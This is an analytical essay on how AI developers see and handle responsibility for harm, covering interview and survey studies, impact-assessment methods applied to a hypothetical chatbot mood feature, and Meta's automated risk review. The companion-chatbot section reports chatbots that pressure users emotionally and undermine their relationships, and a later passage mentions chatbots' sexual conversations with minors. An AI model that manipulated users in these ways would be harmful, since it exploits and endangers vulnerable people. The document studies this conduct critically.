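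One employee complained that staff ticked the boxes in an ethics framework and then considered themselves no longer responsible. This person wanted the team to take responsibility for the outcome of a task as well as the task itself. Others said that fast development cycles left engineers no time to think beyond the immediate problem.

The researchers recommended giving maintenance more recognition and letting employees admit mistakes without becoming scapegoats. They were applying feminist theories of care, which may have made them especially likely to notice neglected maintenance. But the neglect is plausible without those theories, since engineers may prefer new work to fixing old bugs, particularly if new work earns promotions.

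### What downstream developers leave to the model's maker

Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 downstream developers for *AI Safety in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*. They analysed 16 of the interviews, discarding two that produced no useful answers, and then surveyed 86 practitioners. Many of the developers could train a model further on their own data, which gives them more control than a team that pays for access to a finished chatbot.

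The interviews covered choosing a model, developing and testing the software, and maintaining it after release. The developers described these practices, among others:

| Practice | Interviewees, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Testing the model's safety | 14 |
| Refining the model or the system around it | 11 |
| Relying on companies to follow safe practices | 8 |
| Filtering the model's inputs and outputs | 7 |
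| Monitoring inputs and outputs after release | 7 |
| Studying information about the model | 5 |
| Examining what datasets contain | 3 |

So developers often trusted a model because of its maker's reputation, then tested for themselves what it produced. Few described looking closely at the model before choosing it. (Someone who didn't mention a practice may still have followed it, so these are minimum figures.)

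What developers called "testing" varied widely in effort. One developer picked questions at random and checked whether the model answered them safely. Another used a language model to grade outputs for bias and false statements, and a third sent low-scoring examples to human reviewers. One interviewee complained that "there is no metric to decide if the model is safe enough", so each team has to decide when to stop testing.

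It makes sense for developers to leave some of this responsibility to the model's maker, but they don't get enough information to know whether their reliance is justified. In the survey, poor documentation tied with lack of staff as the challenge that developers agreed with most strongly, at 4.26 out of 5. One interviewee said that published benchmarks often didn't match the task his project needed. Developers seem to rely on the makers partly because they have no practical alternative.

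Survey respondents paid more attention to how a model behaves than to how people might misuse it. On a four-point frequency scale, they averaged 3.22 for testing the safety of the model's behaviour and 2.94 for testing for misuse. They averaged 2.86 for collecting users' feedback about safety, and about 13% never collected it. A team that neglects this feedback would be unlikely to learn that its customers were becoming dependent on the product.

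Gao and colleagues compared these answers with 874 cases in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms and near-harms. About 31% of the cases involved irresponsible or unintended use, including relying too much on a system's output. Survey respondents rated this the least important of eight concerns, though they still gave it 4.21 out of 5. They may underrate it, but the incidents didn't necessarily involve their products, and the database includes only reported cases.

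Developers can also shift responsibility to users. One interviewee described disclaimers in the documentation as a way to avoid responsibility for safety failures. Another worked closely with the legal and compliance teams on sensitive customer data and said, "if they say no, I just stop". Those teams could prevent a use of data without first persuading him that it was harmful.

### Excuses, or accurate reports of limited power?

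Griffin, Green and Welie (2025) are more critical of developers' accounts of their responsibility. In *Excuses, excuses*, they reinterpret existing studies using Thompson's problem of many hands and Nissenbaum's work on it. They argue that developers are central to the business and science of AI but marginal as moral agents, and that this is morally unjustifiable.

According to a Devdiscourse news summary, *‘Problem of many hands’ shields AI developers from blame*, Griffin, Green and Welie's *Excuses, excuses* covers four excuses that developers give: they didn't intend the harmful use, they couldn't have known about it, their employer compelled them, or some harm is inevitable. In reply to the first, the paper argues that a developer who can foresee a misuse should at least take some steps to prevent it. It also finds evidence that developers see themselves as responsible for more than their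 role, but lack a community that could examine their choices and often work in places that make it hard to act morally.

Widder and Nafus heard similar statements but were more sympathetic. They wrote that the translation engineer's remarks "felt like statements of fact, not attempts to be exculpatory". The researchers at the multinational also doubted that engineers who pointed to deployers were necessarily deflecting blame, because the engineers knew that other people's decisions affected what their systems did.

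Asking what the developers could have done is more useful than asking whether they were sincere, because people can sincerely believe a bad excuse. Griffin has also interviewed developers, and iHub (2026), a research centre on digitalisation and society, advertised a talk on those interviews as covering "the excuses they use to avoid taking responsibility for their creations". Some of her evidence, however, supports the developers.

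In 2022 Griffin interviewed 40 developers from several countries. She asked 37 of them whether they could pause a project, or pull part of a system out of use, while someone investigated a possible harm. Seventeen said yes. Of the other 20, 13 said they could only take the problem to a manager, and seven said they could do neither. Developers also said they had less power to intervene after a system's release, which is when evidence of slow harms would arrive.

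These answers count against the claim that developers never have any control, but they don't refute the narrower claim, which many developers make, that their control is limited. The engineer who compared his work to making pipes might be able to pause his project for a week, but he still wouldn't know what a customer was doing with last year's version. Developers can also have limited power in a company that acts on ethical concerns. One of Widder and Nafus's participants learned from an executive announcement that his company had cancelled two of his team's large contracts on ethical grounds. He agreed with the decision, but nobody had involved him in it.

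However, developers may overlook power they do have. Griffin's interviewees described choosing which data to keep and how to trade safety against fairness, often without recognising that these technical choices were also ethical ones. Maastricht University's *AI's moral architects* reports Griffin's view that we should treat developers as professionals who make moral decisions with their code. For the mood feature, the engineer who decides how long to store a sad message is making such a decision, even if her ticket describes it only as setting a retention period.

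It is harder to choose between the two interpretations in the case of the virtual-reality lead. He was probably right that he knew little about his users, but he welcomed the arrangement that kept him ignorant and wanted it to go further, so his ignorance is a poor excuse. The user-experience researcher was in nearly the opposite position. He had relevant knowledge and thought it might be useful, but his company gave the assessments to somebody else.

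Developers seem mostly right that they can't control how others use their work, but too quick to conclude that they have nothing left to do. If a company teaches ethics, that might help an engineer notice that a retention period affects users. It would do much less for the four people in Griffin's interviews who knew what they thought was right but couldn't do it. Three of the four left their team or their company.

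### Companion chatbots from the user's side

None of these interview studies focuses on the people who make companion chatbots, which is unfortunate because those products raise the question of responsibility especially directly. Interviews with users suggest some questions to ask the makers.

In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), users described companions that told them they were needed and called the relationship irreplaceable. One woman's companion constantly asked her to reassure it of her love. When another woman's parents didn't support her going to a concert, her companion suggested they might not understand how precious the experience was to her. Users said these appeals worked and that they felt obliged to look after the companion.

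The users couldn't know why their companions produced such messages. A designer may have written an instruction to express needs. The underlying model may have learned the pattern from romantic fiction without anyone at the app company removing it. Or the company may have chosen a needier version because people stayed longer with it in an A/B test. A designer who wrote the instruction could hardly say that the behaviour was outside her control. If it came from the model, the app company and the model's maker could each blame the other, and an interviewer would need to find out whether either had tested for it.

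### What volunteers can't show

Developers who agree to an interview about responsibility may differ from those who ignore the invitation. Gao and colleagues contacted 667 users of Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. Seventeen booked an interview and 13 turned up, so the team recruited five more from its own professional network. Widder and Nafus also relied partly on existing contacts and referrals. At the multinational, a contact inside the company introduced the first interviewees, who then suggested others. The project's focus on gender and feminism may also have attracted people who already liked the idea.

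Griffin and her colleagues acknowledge that their volunteers may have been unusually concerned about ethics. They argue that including less interested developers would only have made their conclusions more pessimistic. That seems likely, but someone with a grievance against an employer also has a reason to talk. Either way, we can't use the 70% in the health-care interviews or the 17 out of 37 in Griffin's to estimate how common these attitudes or powers are among developers in general.

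Griffin and her participants agreed not to discuss specific projects, deployments or companies. This probably helped people speak freely, since some feared reprisals from employers, but it also makes their accounts harder to check. If a developer says she could pause a launch, readers can't compare that claim with what happened at any particular launch.

One engineer told Widder and Nafus about a client who wanted to use computer vision to track garment workers. In the training videos, she saw people working from six in the morning until nine at night. The system would have recorded workers on a break as doing nothing. Nobody on her team really wanted the project, so they kept giving it low priority until the client withdrew.

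By her account, concern about harm kept a product from being built. But the client may have left for other reasons, and it may have found another supplier. If it did find one, the workers were monitored by cameras anyway, and she would have had no way of knowing.

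## What surveys and repeat interviews show about attitudes

Surveys reach more people than interviews do, and repeat interviews let researchers look for changes in attitude. Both methods are better at showing whether developers care about harm than at showing what they do about it.

### Has awareness risen?

Deng and colleagues conclude that practitioners have become more aware of responsible AI. They define awareness as recognising that issues such as fairness and transparency exist, matter, and are relevant to one's employer, even if one doesn't work on them. In studies published between 2019 and 2022, many developers hadn't thought of these issues as relevant to their work until a researcher asked, and some believed their work raised no such issues. Later studies more often describe people in ordinary technical roles who can explain why the issues matter.

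Many papers fit this pattern, but most of them studied people only once. If one team interviewed engineers in 2020 and another interviewed different engineers in 2024, the answers may differ because attitudes changed or because the teams asked different people different questions. Some researchers instead asked practitioners whether awareness had grown since they started working on AI, and the practitioners said it had. But people learn about a field's problems as they work in it, so they could report growing awareness even if this year's newcomers know no more than earlier newcomers did.

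Two studies allow a more direct comparison over time. Oldfield asked new people the questions from an old survey, and Vaast went back to people she had already interviewed.

### The same questions for different people

Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues interviewed 35 practitioners and surveyed 267 for *Improving fairness in machine learning systems* (2019). Oldfield advertised the same questions to more than 2,000 people for *Technical challenges and perception* (2023), and 21 answered.

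A larger share of these respondents, 45%, said they prioritised fairness, which Oldfield thinks "could indicate a general move" in that direction. If 20 people answered this question, which would explain the round percentages, then nine gave this answer, and the 95% confidence interval is about 26% to 66%. Oldfield ran no statistical tests and warns that the answers don't apply to practitioners generally.

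The respondents also worked at companies of different sizes. Half of Oldfield's were at companies with fewer than 250 employees, while Holstein's survey reached many more people at very large companies. That difference alone could create an apparent trend. If, to use invented numbers, 50% of practitioners at small companies and 30% at large ones prioritised fairness, and nobody ever changed their mind, a survey with a fifth of its respondents from small companies would find 34%, and a later one with half from small companies would find 40%.

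In the original survey, 71% of respondents said that tools showing the side effects of fixing a fairness problem would be very useful. In Oldfield's later survey, about 11% did. Oldfield suggests that such tools may have become available in the meantime, but her respondents still wanted most of the other tools on the list, so it seems more likely that she reached a different sort of practitioner.

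The dates are also a problem. Deng and colleagues count Oldfield's article among the recent studies that show greater awareness because it is in a 2024 journal volume. But Oldfield describes the survey as a 2021 study, which puts the answers in the period when awareness was supposedly low. On the question closest to actual work, the comparison suggests less awareness, since more of Oldfield's respondents had control over data collection but fewer considered fairness while doing it.

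Some practitioners refused to take the survey because their employers might not like the answers. Several of them then answered similar questions in a second survey, which Oldfield presented as being about perceptions of AI. People with something unflattering to report may therefore be missing from the original 21.

### The same people three years later

For *Experiencing and Addressing the Moral Ambivalence of Developing Digital Technology* (2025), Vaast interviewed AI developers in 2020 and again in 2023. Deng and colleagues report that she spoke to the same 26 practitioners each time. Vaast counts 55 interviews in 2020 and 43 in 2023. The two accounts would be consistent if 26 people took part in both rounds.

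Asking the same people again gives a stronger comparison, because a different mix of people can't explain a change in the answers. In 2023 the practitioners, whether or not they had much experience of responsible-AI work, said that those around them were treating AI ethics as more important than before.

The repeat interviews still aren't a clean measurement of changing attitudes. The developers were three years further into their careers, and the earlier interview may have made them notice the subject. Those who agreed to talk again may have cared about it more than those who didn't. ChatGPT had also come out in November 2022, so by the second round everyone had heard much public argument about AI. The practitioners were also describing a change in the people around them, which is not quite the same as a change in their own views.

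Awareness probably rose, since so many studies suggest it, but nobody has a good estimate of how much. It also may not be a single quantity. Vaast was studying moral ambivalence, the difficulty of deciding what to do when there are reasonable arguments for opposite courses. A developer of the mood feature could become more aware both that users might depend on its messages and that some of them have no other comfort, and end up less sure whether to cap the messages.

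### More aware, but short of skills

More than 120 of the 161 papers in the review report that practitioners lack expertise or training, including people whose job is responsible AI. Separately, more than 120 report that companies give this work low priority. With only 161 papers in total, at least 81 must report both problems. (These are counts of papers, so they don't show what share of practitioners is untrained, or how badly.)

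The gaps in expertise affected even practitioners who were aware of the issue and trying to address it. Some ran every fairness metric in a toolkit without understanding what each one measured, then used the results to argue that their model was fair. Others tried to prevent discrimination by deleting sex from the data, although a model can often infer it from other information. Data scientists put too much trust in charts that were supposed to explain a model, and found reasons to accept suspicious behaviour.

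Generative AI seems to have widened the gap. A fairness toolkit built for a loan-scoring model compares decisions across groups, but a chatbot can give an almost unlimited range of answers, and it is often unclear which groups they affect. Practitioners working on conversational systems told researchers that existing toolkits were little help in assessing emotional manipulation or inappropriate tone. The team behind the mood feature could therefore agree that dependence matters but not know how to test for it.

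### What practitioners put first

Four papers in the review compared how practitioners rank values, and privacy came top in all four. In two of them, practitioners also placed fairness and transparency among the higher priorities, while in the other two they ranked them below concerns such as reliability and safety. Different samples and settings probably explain much of the difference.

Privacy also came first in a larger survey by Baldwin, Ghanavati and Wörsdörfer (2025), reported in *Understanding Ethical Practices in AI*. In August and September 2024 they collected usable answers from 414 people in 43 countries. They recruited 276 through Prolific, a website that pays study participants, and 138 through online forums. About 47% were developers, architects or data scientists, and the others included managers, requirements analysts, testers and security staff. The invitation said the survey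 was about AI practices and left out the word "ethics" to avoid attracting mainly people who already cared about ethics.

Of the 307 respondents who had worked on AI development, 92% were at least somewhat familiar with data protection and privacy, compared with 76% for democracy and the rule of law. They also considered privacy more than any other principle in their work. Baldwin and colleagues think this is because privacy is an older and more tangible idea.

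But respondents can rank only the principles listed in the survey, and dependence on a product is not one of them, although "harm prevention" would cover it. A developer could truthfully say she takes harm prevention seriously while thinking only of leaked data and offensive answers.

Practitioners' priorities have also differed from the public's. In 2022, before ChatGPT, Jakesch and colleagues compared AI practitioners with a representative sample of Americans and a group of crowdworkers. According to Deng and colleagues' summary, the public gave transparency, accountability and privacy higher priority than practitioners did. Practitioners can thus rank privacy first and still give it less weight than their users would. Practitioners were more inclined to put fairness first, while the public leaned towards safety and privacy. The survey is too old to show what people now want from a chatbot,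 but it gives product teams a reason not to assume that their users share their priorities.

### How law and region shape the answers

Practitioners often learn about these issues from the rules that apply to them. In the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, Europeans often mentioned the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, and Australians mentioned their government's AI ethics principles. Americans and Britons more often learned about the issues from company policies and public debate.

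Law affects motives as well. In Oldfield's small survey, 68% of those asked why they prioritised fairness wanted to avoid breaking the law and 58% wanted to avoid a public-relations disaster. Oldfield emphasises these defensive reasons, but 60% also cited ethical responsibility and 95% wanted better products. A survey can't show which of these motives would still influence decisions if they conflicted with a launch date.

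Deng and colleagues say that studies of European practitioners show consistently higher awareness. Baldwin and colleagues found nearly the opposite. On average, Europeans were the least familiar with every principle except privacy, where they matched North Americans. This result is fairly weak. The researchers ran 16 statistical tests, so they required a p-value below 0.05 ÷ 16, or about 0.003, to limit false positives. The regional difference, with a p-value of 0.01, missed that threshold, though women's greater familiarity with the principles met it. Participants also rated their own familiarity, and people who have had to comply with a detailed law may be more aware of what they don't know.

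Both findings can be right if regulation mainly draws attention to what it covers. Europeans knew the EU's AI Act better than anyone else did, but they knew other governments' initiatives less well than North Americans did. If regulation does work this way, New York's new restrictions on companion features may do more than any general set of principles to make developers notice emotional dependence.

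Differences between countries can also reflect disagreement rather than ignorance. One study in the review found that American practitioners worried about big data worsening racial and gender inequality, while Chinese practitioners expected it to narrow income gaps between regions. Deng and colleagues treat this optimism as a sign of low awareness, but a person can know about a risk and still think the benefits are larger. Training might not change that person's mind.

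### Who should answer for harm

Survey figures on responsibility are scarcer than figures on values. Baldwin and colleagues asked 61 people who manage AI work, including product managers and chief executives, who was responsible for making sure that their company followed AI ethics principles. They could choose more than one answer:

| Responsible party | Managers who chose it |
|---|---|
| AI development team | 64% |
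| Upper management | 64% |
| AI ethics committee | 43% |
| Internal legal and compliance team | 43% |

The managers who answered chose just over two parties each on average. That may fairly describe shared work, but it doesn't resolve the problem of many hands, because the answers don't show who would have to act if the parties disagreed. The options also included only parties inside the company, so a manager who thought the customer or the model's maker was responsible could not select either. One did write that "we cannot control the end usage".

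The question was about following principles, which is easier to agree on than responsibility for an injury. A product manager might readily say that the development team should uphold fairness, but give a different answer if asked who should face the family of a user who was harmed.

### Telling programmers that it is their job

In *‘It wasn’t me’*, Román Almánzar, Grüning and Edinger-Schons (2024) ran an experiment on 263 programmers living in the United States to test whether feeling responsible makes them more willing to prevent harm.

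Each programmer read one of two short texts, chosen at random. One said that leading experts agree a programmer's role is mainly technical, and that correcting bias against groups such as women, Black people and disabled people is a job for specialised teams, companies and governments. The other said that experts agree the role is both technical and ethical, so programmers share that job. The programmers then rated statements such as "I will take corrective action to prevent further harm to marginalized groups" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

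Román Almánzar and colleagues also measured whether participants favoured equality between social groups, and split them at the middle score. These are the average intentions to correct bias:

| Participants | Told it is others' job | Told it is also theirs |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 4.72 | 5.36 |
| Less in favour of group equality | 3.71 | 5.02 |
| More in favour of group equality | 5.61 | 5.70 |

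The message about responsibility made a difference almost entirely among people less committed to equality. The others intended to correct bias whatever they had read.

No group read a neutral text, so it isn't clear whether being told to share the responsibility raised people's intentions, being told to leave it to others lowered them, or both. If the difference came mostly from the second, a company might achieve more by no longer telling engineers that ethics belongs to the legal department than by giving them inspiring talks about it.

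The researchers say they measured "moral imagination", which they define as anticipating harm to people whom designers overlook. But participants read about the harm in the texts and answered questions about whether they would act on it, so the experiment can't test whether developers fail to imagine harms.

### From concern to intention to action

The same experiment suggests that programmers' intentions can change separately from their level of concern. The texts changed what programmers said they would do, but had no statistically significant effect on how serious they thought AI bias was (p = 0.09, so a small effect is quite possible). On average, they rated its seriousness just under 4 out of 7. It seems people can intend to fix a problem they consider only moderately serious because they have come to see it as part of their job.

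The participants' stated intentions are weak evidence of what they would do. They answered within minutes of reading what "leading experts" supposedly believed, and they could agree without having to delay a launch, argue with a manager or give up a rise in the share of users who return.

Surveys about what developers do rely on self-reports. In Baldwin and colleagues' survey, 68% of respondents with AI development experience said they always or often consider ethics principles in their work. A developer who briefly considered whether users might become dependent on the mood feature, then shipped it unchanged, could truthfully give that answer.

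Developers' answers are less reassuring when the questions are more specific. Cleaning data and monitoring performance were among the most common ways to reduce risk, while ethical and privacy impact assessments were among the least common. About 65% of the 107 developers who answered said their company carried out ethics-related risk and impact assessments, but some described these as security checks or peer reviews, so the developers evidently counted several different activities as assessments.

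One AI researcher said of the ethics statements in academic papers, "Honestly I lie". The researcher regarded the section as an annoyance and each time wrote variations of the same two sentences saying that the work posed no risk. So at least one author's bland statements had little to do with the failure of imagination that Boyarskaya and colleagues suspected.

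## How impact assessments of AI features work

By 2021 there were 38 methods for assessing the impact of AI. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Impact Assessment Template* (2022) is worth reading closely because the whole form is public and comes with a detailed guide.

### What teams write in Microsoft's template

In the 2022 version of its Responsible AI Standard, an internal rulebook, Microsoft told teams to complete the assessment early, usually while defining the product's purpose. This is the early stage in Collingridge's dilemma, when a product is easy to change but its effects are hard to predict.

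The team first describes the system and lists its intended uses, meaning who will use it, for what task and where. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Impact Assessment Guide* (2022) illustrates this with a hypothetical hospital system that predicts how long patients will stay. Staff use the predictions to allocate beds, and administrators use them to schedule nurses' shifts. The team fills in the next part of the form separately for each use because a wrong prediction would hurt different people in each case.

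That part is mostly about stakeholders, the people a system may affect. The guide has ten prompts to help teams think of them, including the people who operate the system, the people it makes predictions about, their families, passers-by and hackers. For each stakeholder, the team writes down possible benefits and harms. In the hospital example, the team lists emergency patients separately from patients with scheduled surgery, because in emergencies the predictions are less accurate and the staff are under more stress.

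The team then considers three fairness goals. It asks whether the system will work worse for some groups, whether it will distribute things like jobs or health care unfairly, and whether its outputs will stereotype, demean or erase anyone. For example, patients on low incomes may have left hospital early because they couldn't afford to stay. A model trained on their records could predict short stays for similar patients who are seriously ill.

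Teams next consider failures and misuse. Misuse includes honest mistakes as well as attacks. Teams also list "unsupported uses", which they can foresee but haven't designed or tested for. In the hospital example, an insurer might refuse to pay for any days beyond the predicted stay. Recording these uses is helpful, but labeling them "unsupported" also lets developers disown the harm by advising customers against the use and doing nothing else. The team reports any use or misuse that meets the criteria for a Sensitive Use review.

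After a short section on data, the team copies all the harms into one table and writes its "initial ideas for mitigations" beside them. It also marks which of the Standard's 17 goals apply to the system, and must meet those goals' requirements.

The last step is sign-off. At a minimum, the product manager checks that the assessment is complete, reviewers confirm that people with different expertise contributed, and the team gets any approvals its part of the company requires before development begins. So a signature on the form doesn't necessarily mean anyone judged the remaining harms acceptable. The team is supposed to update the assessment at least once a year, whenever it adds an intended use, and before each new release stage.

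Most of the guide's prompts are about what would happen if something went wrong, such as the system performing unreliably, staff misunderstanding its outputs, or nobody overseeing it. A team could answer all of these carefully and never consider a user who becomes dependent on a chatbot that works well. The closest prompt is about whether the system could cause physical or psychological injury, but it includes no guidance on what kind of injury to look for.

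Microsoft doesn't seem to have published a newer version of this template, though it has changed the process around it. Microsoft's *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026) describes a rewritten Standard that combines core requirements for every system with extra ones for particular scenarios. More than 80 employees from over 30 teams worked on the rewrite, according to Microsoft's 2026 transparency report. The company has also issued new templates for documents that explain its products to customers. Employees now answer a short questionnaire that selects their requirements, so today's assessments may look quite different from the 2022 form.

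Microsoft's *RAI Assessment Template*, a separate form on one of the company's GitHub sites, still refers to the 2022 Standard. It is meant partly to produce "backlog items", which are entries on the engineers' to-do list. This is a sensible addition, because engineers are more likely to act on a task in their backlog than on a paragraph in a document they finished months ago.

### The template applied to the mood feature

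A short assessment of the mood feature might contain these answers:

| Part of the form | Answer |
|---|---|
| Intended use | Adults using the chatbot at home get a message asking about something that worried them |
| Stakeholders | Users, their friends and partners, and anyone they tell the chatbot about |
| Benefits | Users don't have to explain everything again, and people with nobody to talk to get some comfort |
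| Harms | Lonely users may replace friends with the chatbot. A cheerful message may reach someone in a crisis |
| Fairness | The model may misread the moods of people writing in a second language |
| Misuse | A controlling partner reads the stored moods |
| Sensitive Use | Yes, because of possible psychological injury |
| Mitigations | At most one message a week, no message text on a locked phone, and deletion of moods after 30 days |
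| Sign-off | The product manager confirms that the form is complete and that a designer and a data scientist contributed |

This is a fairly good assessment. It names dependence specifically enough for someone to act on it, which many real assessments may not do. But the team wrote "at most one message a week" because it sounded reasonable, and the harms table has no column for how anyone would find out whether the limit works. (One of the 17 goals covers monitoring after release, so the team should return to this later.)

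The table also doesn't rank the harms. A team with two weeks left before launch could hide the text on locked phones, which takes an afternoon, and leave the hard problems for the next version. The team could then truthfully report that it had adopted some of the mitigations.

### Scoring possible failures

Engineers in other industries have a standard way of deciding which problems to fix first. In failure mode and effects analysis, which the American military introduced in the late 1940s, a team goes through a system part by part and lists how each part could fail, what would cause the failure and what it would do to people. The team then gives each failure three scores from 1 to 10:

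- Severity is how bad the effect would be.
- Occurrence is how often the failure is likely to happen.
- Detection is how hard it would be to catch the failure before it reaches anyone, so a high score is bad.

Multiplying the three gives a risk priority number between 1 and 1,000. For the mood feature, two of the entries might be:

| Failure | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
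| The chatbot misses signs that a user is suicidal and sends a cheerful message | 9 | 3 | 8 | 216 |
| The chatbot asks about the wrong event | 4 | 6 | 3 | 72 |

The team would start with the missed crisis, which seems right. The scores also help the team find specific disagreements to investigate, such as when a designer gives the missed crisis a 3 for occurrence and a data scientist gives it a 7.

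But the arithmetic can mislead, because the scores are only ranks. A failure with an occurrence score of 6 is more common than one with a score of 3, but not necessarily twice as common. Suppose the team's scale uses 3 for a failure that affects 1 user in 100,000 and 6 for one that affects 1 in 1,000. The wrong question is then a hundred times as common as the missed crisis, but its occurrence score is only twice as high. Using the real ratio, the missed crisis gets 9 × 1 × 8 = 72 and the wrong question gets 4 × 100 × 3 = 1,200, so the order reverses.

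Severity has the same problem. In the formula, a missed crisis counts as 2.25 times as bad as an irrelevant question (9 ÷ 4). If the team thinks it is a thousand times as bad, the products become 1,000 × 1 × 8 = 8,000 and 1 × 100 × 3 = 300, and the missed crisis ranks first again. The order therefore depends on how far apart the ranks are, which the team has not decided.

Multiplication also lets a low score on one scale offset a high score on another. Suppose a new filter holds back messages after any mention of self-harm and lowers the occurrence score for missed crises from 3 to 1. The product falls to 9 × 1 × 8 = 72, the same as for the wrong question, though few people would consider the two equally urgent. A possibly fatal failure that scores 10 × 2 × 2 = 40 would even rank below a nuisance that scores 3 × 4 × 4 = 48.

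The car industry has largely stopped multiplying the scores together, for similar reasons. A handbook that American and German industry groups published in 2019 replaced this method with a table that assigns each combination of scores a high, medium or low priority and gives most weight to severity. A product team could get much of the benefit more simply by discussing every failure that scores 9 or 10 for severity before looking at any multiplied scores.

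A better formula wouldn't help much with dependence, though, because the method starts from parts that fail, and users can become dependent even when every part works. Someone could add "users like the messages too much" to the list of failures, but they would have to think of it themselves.

### Looking for harm when nothing has failed

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed system-theoretic process analysis because accidents can happen even when every component does what its designers specified. The analysis treats safety as a problem of control. A controller, such as a pilot or a piece of software, acts on its model of what is happening, and an action that is safe in one situation may be dangerous in another.

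Leveson and John Thomas set out four steps in their *STPA Handbook* (2018). A team could apply them to the mood feature as follows.

1. **Define the losses.** The team decides which outcomes it wants to prevent. One is that a user loses contact with friends. The team also describes the hazard that could lead there, which is that the chatbot keeps encouraging conversation while the user withdraws from other people.
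2. **Draw the control structure.** The scheduling software decides when to send a message. It gets feedback about whether the user replied and came back. The product team controls the software by setting limits, and its own feedback is a dashboard showing the share of users who return.
3. **Find unsafe control actions.** The team takes each action, here "send a follow-up message", and asks when it would be unsafe.
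4. **Explain how they could happen.** For each unsafe action, the team works out why the software or the people in charge of it might take that action anyway.

In the third step, the method has four standard ways for an action to be unsafe:

| How the action is unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| The software doesn't take it when it is needed | A user who was promised a message the day after a frightening diagnosis hears nothing |
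| The software takes it when it is harmful | A user who now talks to nobody else gets another invitation to chat |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The chatbot asks how an interview went before the interview has taken place |
| It stops too soon or continues too long | The messages continue for months after the user has stopped mentioning friends |

The fourth step is the most useful here. The likely reason the software would send more messages to someone who is withdrawing from other people is that lonely users reply more often, and the software counts replies as a sign that its messages are welcome. If it adjusts the number of messages to each user's replies, it will contact the loneliest people most. The dashboard will show this as success, so the product team won't correct it. Neither the software nor the team has any information about the user's friendships.

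This suggests a more specific mitigation than the weekly cap. The team could require that frequent replies from a user never cause the software to send that user more messages. It could also look for better feedback, for instance by occasionally asking a sample of users how often they see friends, although some would find the question intrusive.

Drawing the control structure takes time, and a large product would have hundreds of control actions to consider. The method also depends on its first step, because a team that lists only data leaks and offensive answers as losses won't find harms such as dependence. It does give teams a systematic way to get from a named harm to a design that would cause it. Researchers have run experiments on whether tools like these help developers find more harms.

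### Meta's move to automated review

Meta carries out tens of thousands of risk and compliance reviews a year. People used to do nearly all of this work. In May 2025, Allyn and Bond reported for NPR that the company planned to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments (*Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy*). They drew on internal documents and interviews with current and former employees.

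Under the old system, risk assessors had to approve an update before a team could release it to billions of users. Under the new one, according to a slide, most teams would complete a questionnaire and receive an "instant decision" listing the risks and what to do about them. The team itself would then verify that it had met the requirements. A person would review a project only if it involved new risks or the team wanted more feedback. The documents also showed that Meta was considering automating reviews in sensitive areas, including AI safety, risks to young people, violent content and falsehoods.

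Meta disputed this account. It said it was automating only low-risk decisions, people still handled novel and complex issues, and it audited the automated decisions. In a statement to Fortune (2025), it neither confirmed nor denied the details. Rob Sherman, its deputy chief privacy officer, went further, telling the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta." He said people write the rules and the system applies them, so nobody needs to remember to tell each team, for example, that a new product has to delete certain data after a certain time. He said the system sends a person anything the rules don't cover.

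Sherman confirmed the questionnaire and the instant decision, so he and NPR's sources disagree mainly about what to call the system and how much it would miss. Both sides have reasons to slant their accounts, since the insiders' jobs were at risk and Sherman was defending his employer.

In October 2025 Meta cut staff in its risk organisation. *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs* (Shibu, 2025), citing a Business Insider report, says that Michel Protti, Meta's chief compliance and privacy officer for products, told employees that technology could now handle routine processes. Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams* puts the number of cuts at more than 100. So the automation replaced some reviewers, even if it was not meant to.

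*How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review* (Protti, 2026) gives Meta's own description of the finished system. AI fills in documents in advance, scans product proposals and looks for problems while engineers are still writing the code. In most cases it does a "first pass", and experts check its accuracy and concentrate on novel or high-impact issues. Manual work is meant to be the fallback. AI has a larger role in this system than it did under Sherman's rules. It is unclear whether an expert checks every review or only some. Protti says the results are clear and the outcomes dramatically better, but gives no figures for how many risks the system finds or misses.

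### Consistency and novel harms

There is a good case for automating much of the review process. A rule about deleting data applies to every team, whereas two tired reviewers may treat the same feature differently. Protti notes that there are hundreds of data protection laws worldwide and that they keep changing, so software will probably track them better than people can. Teams also learn the requirements before they have built a design they would hate to change, which partly solves Collingridge's problem for known harms. The old reviews were also imperfect. Katie Harbath, who worked on public policy at Facebook for a decade, told Allyn and Bond that a company wanting both speed and quality would need more AI, though with human checks.

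The main weakness is that the system has to recognise a novel harm before it can send it to a person. Suppose the mood feature's product manager answers in a questionnaire that the feature stores personal data and is not for children. The instant decision requires the team to add a deletion page and limit how long it keeps the moods. Once the team does both, the feature has better privacy protection than many human reviewers would have achieved. But if the questionnaire didn't cover lonely adults, nothing in the answers marks the feature as novel, and the experts never see it.

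The quality of an assessment also depends on who fills in the questionnaire. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, pointed out that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts, and that the company judges them partly on how quickly they launch products. He said some earlier self-assessments had become "box-checking exercises that miss significant risks".

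A current language model given a full description of the mood feature could easily suggest that some users might become dependent on it. EPIC, an American privacy campaign group, therefore seems to go too far in arguing that AI can't accurately assess risks that depend on who will use a product and in what circumstances. The bigger problem is that the model would usually be given only what the product team chose to write, whereas a human reviewer can ask the team awkward questions in a meeting and notice when nobody wants to answer.

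EPIC's argument that automation can't fix bad policies is stronger. It says Meta changed its chatbot rules only after news outlets reported on the chatbots' sexual conversations with minors. Until then, an automated reviewer would have consistently applied the old rules.

Meta audits its automated reviews, but the audits are better at finding common mistakes than rare ones. In an invented example, Meta automates 18,000 reviews a year and 18 of them miss a serious new harm. If auditors check a random 5% of the reviews, there is about a 40% chance that they check none of those 18. Even if they check one, they have to recognise a harm that the rules don't mention.

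Meta hasn't published the data needed to tell whether automated review makes users safer overall. The company could test this by having the automated system and experienced reviewers assess the same sample of proposals independently, then comparing both sets of assessments with the complaints and incidents that followed. Until then, it seems reasonable to expect automated review to do better on routine privacy and security requirements and worse on harms like dependence. Harms of the second kind may be far fewer but still include most of those that people end up caring about.

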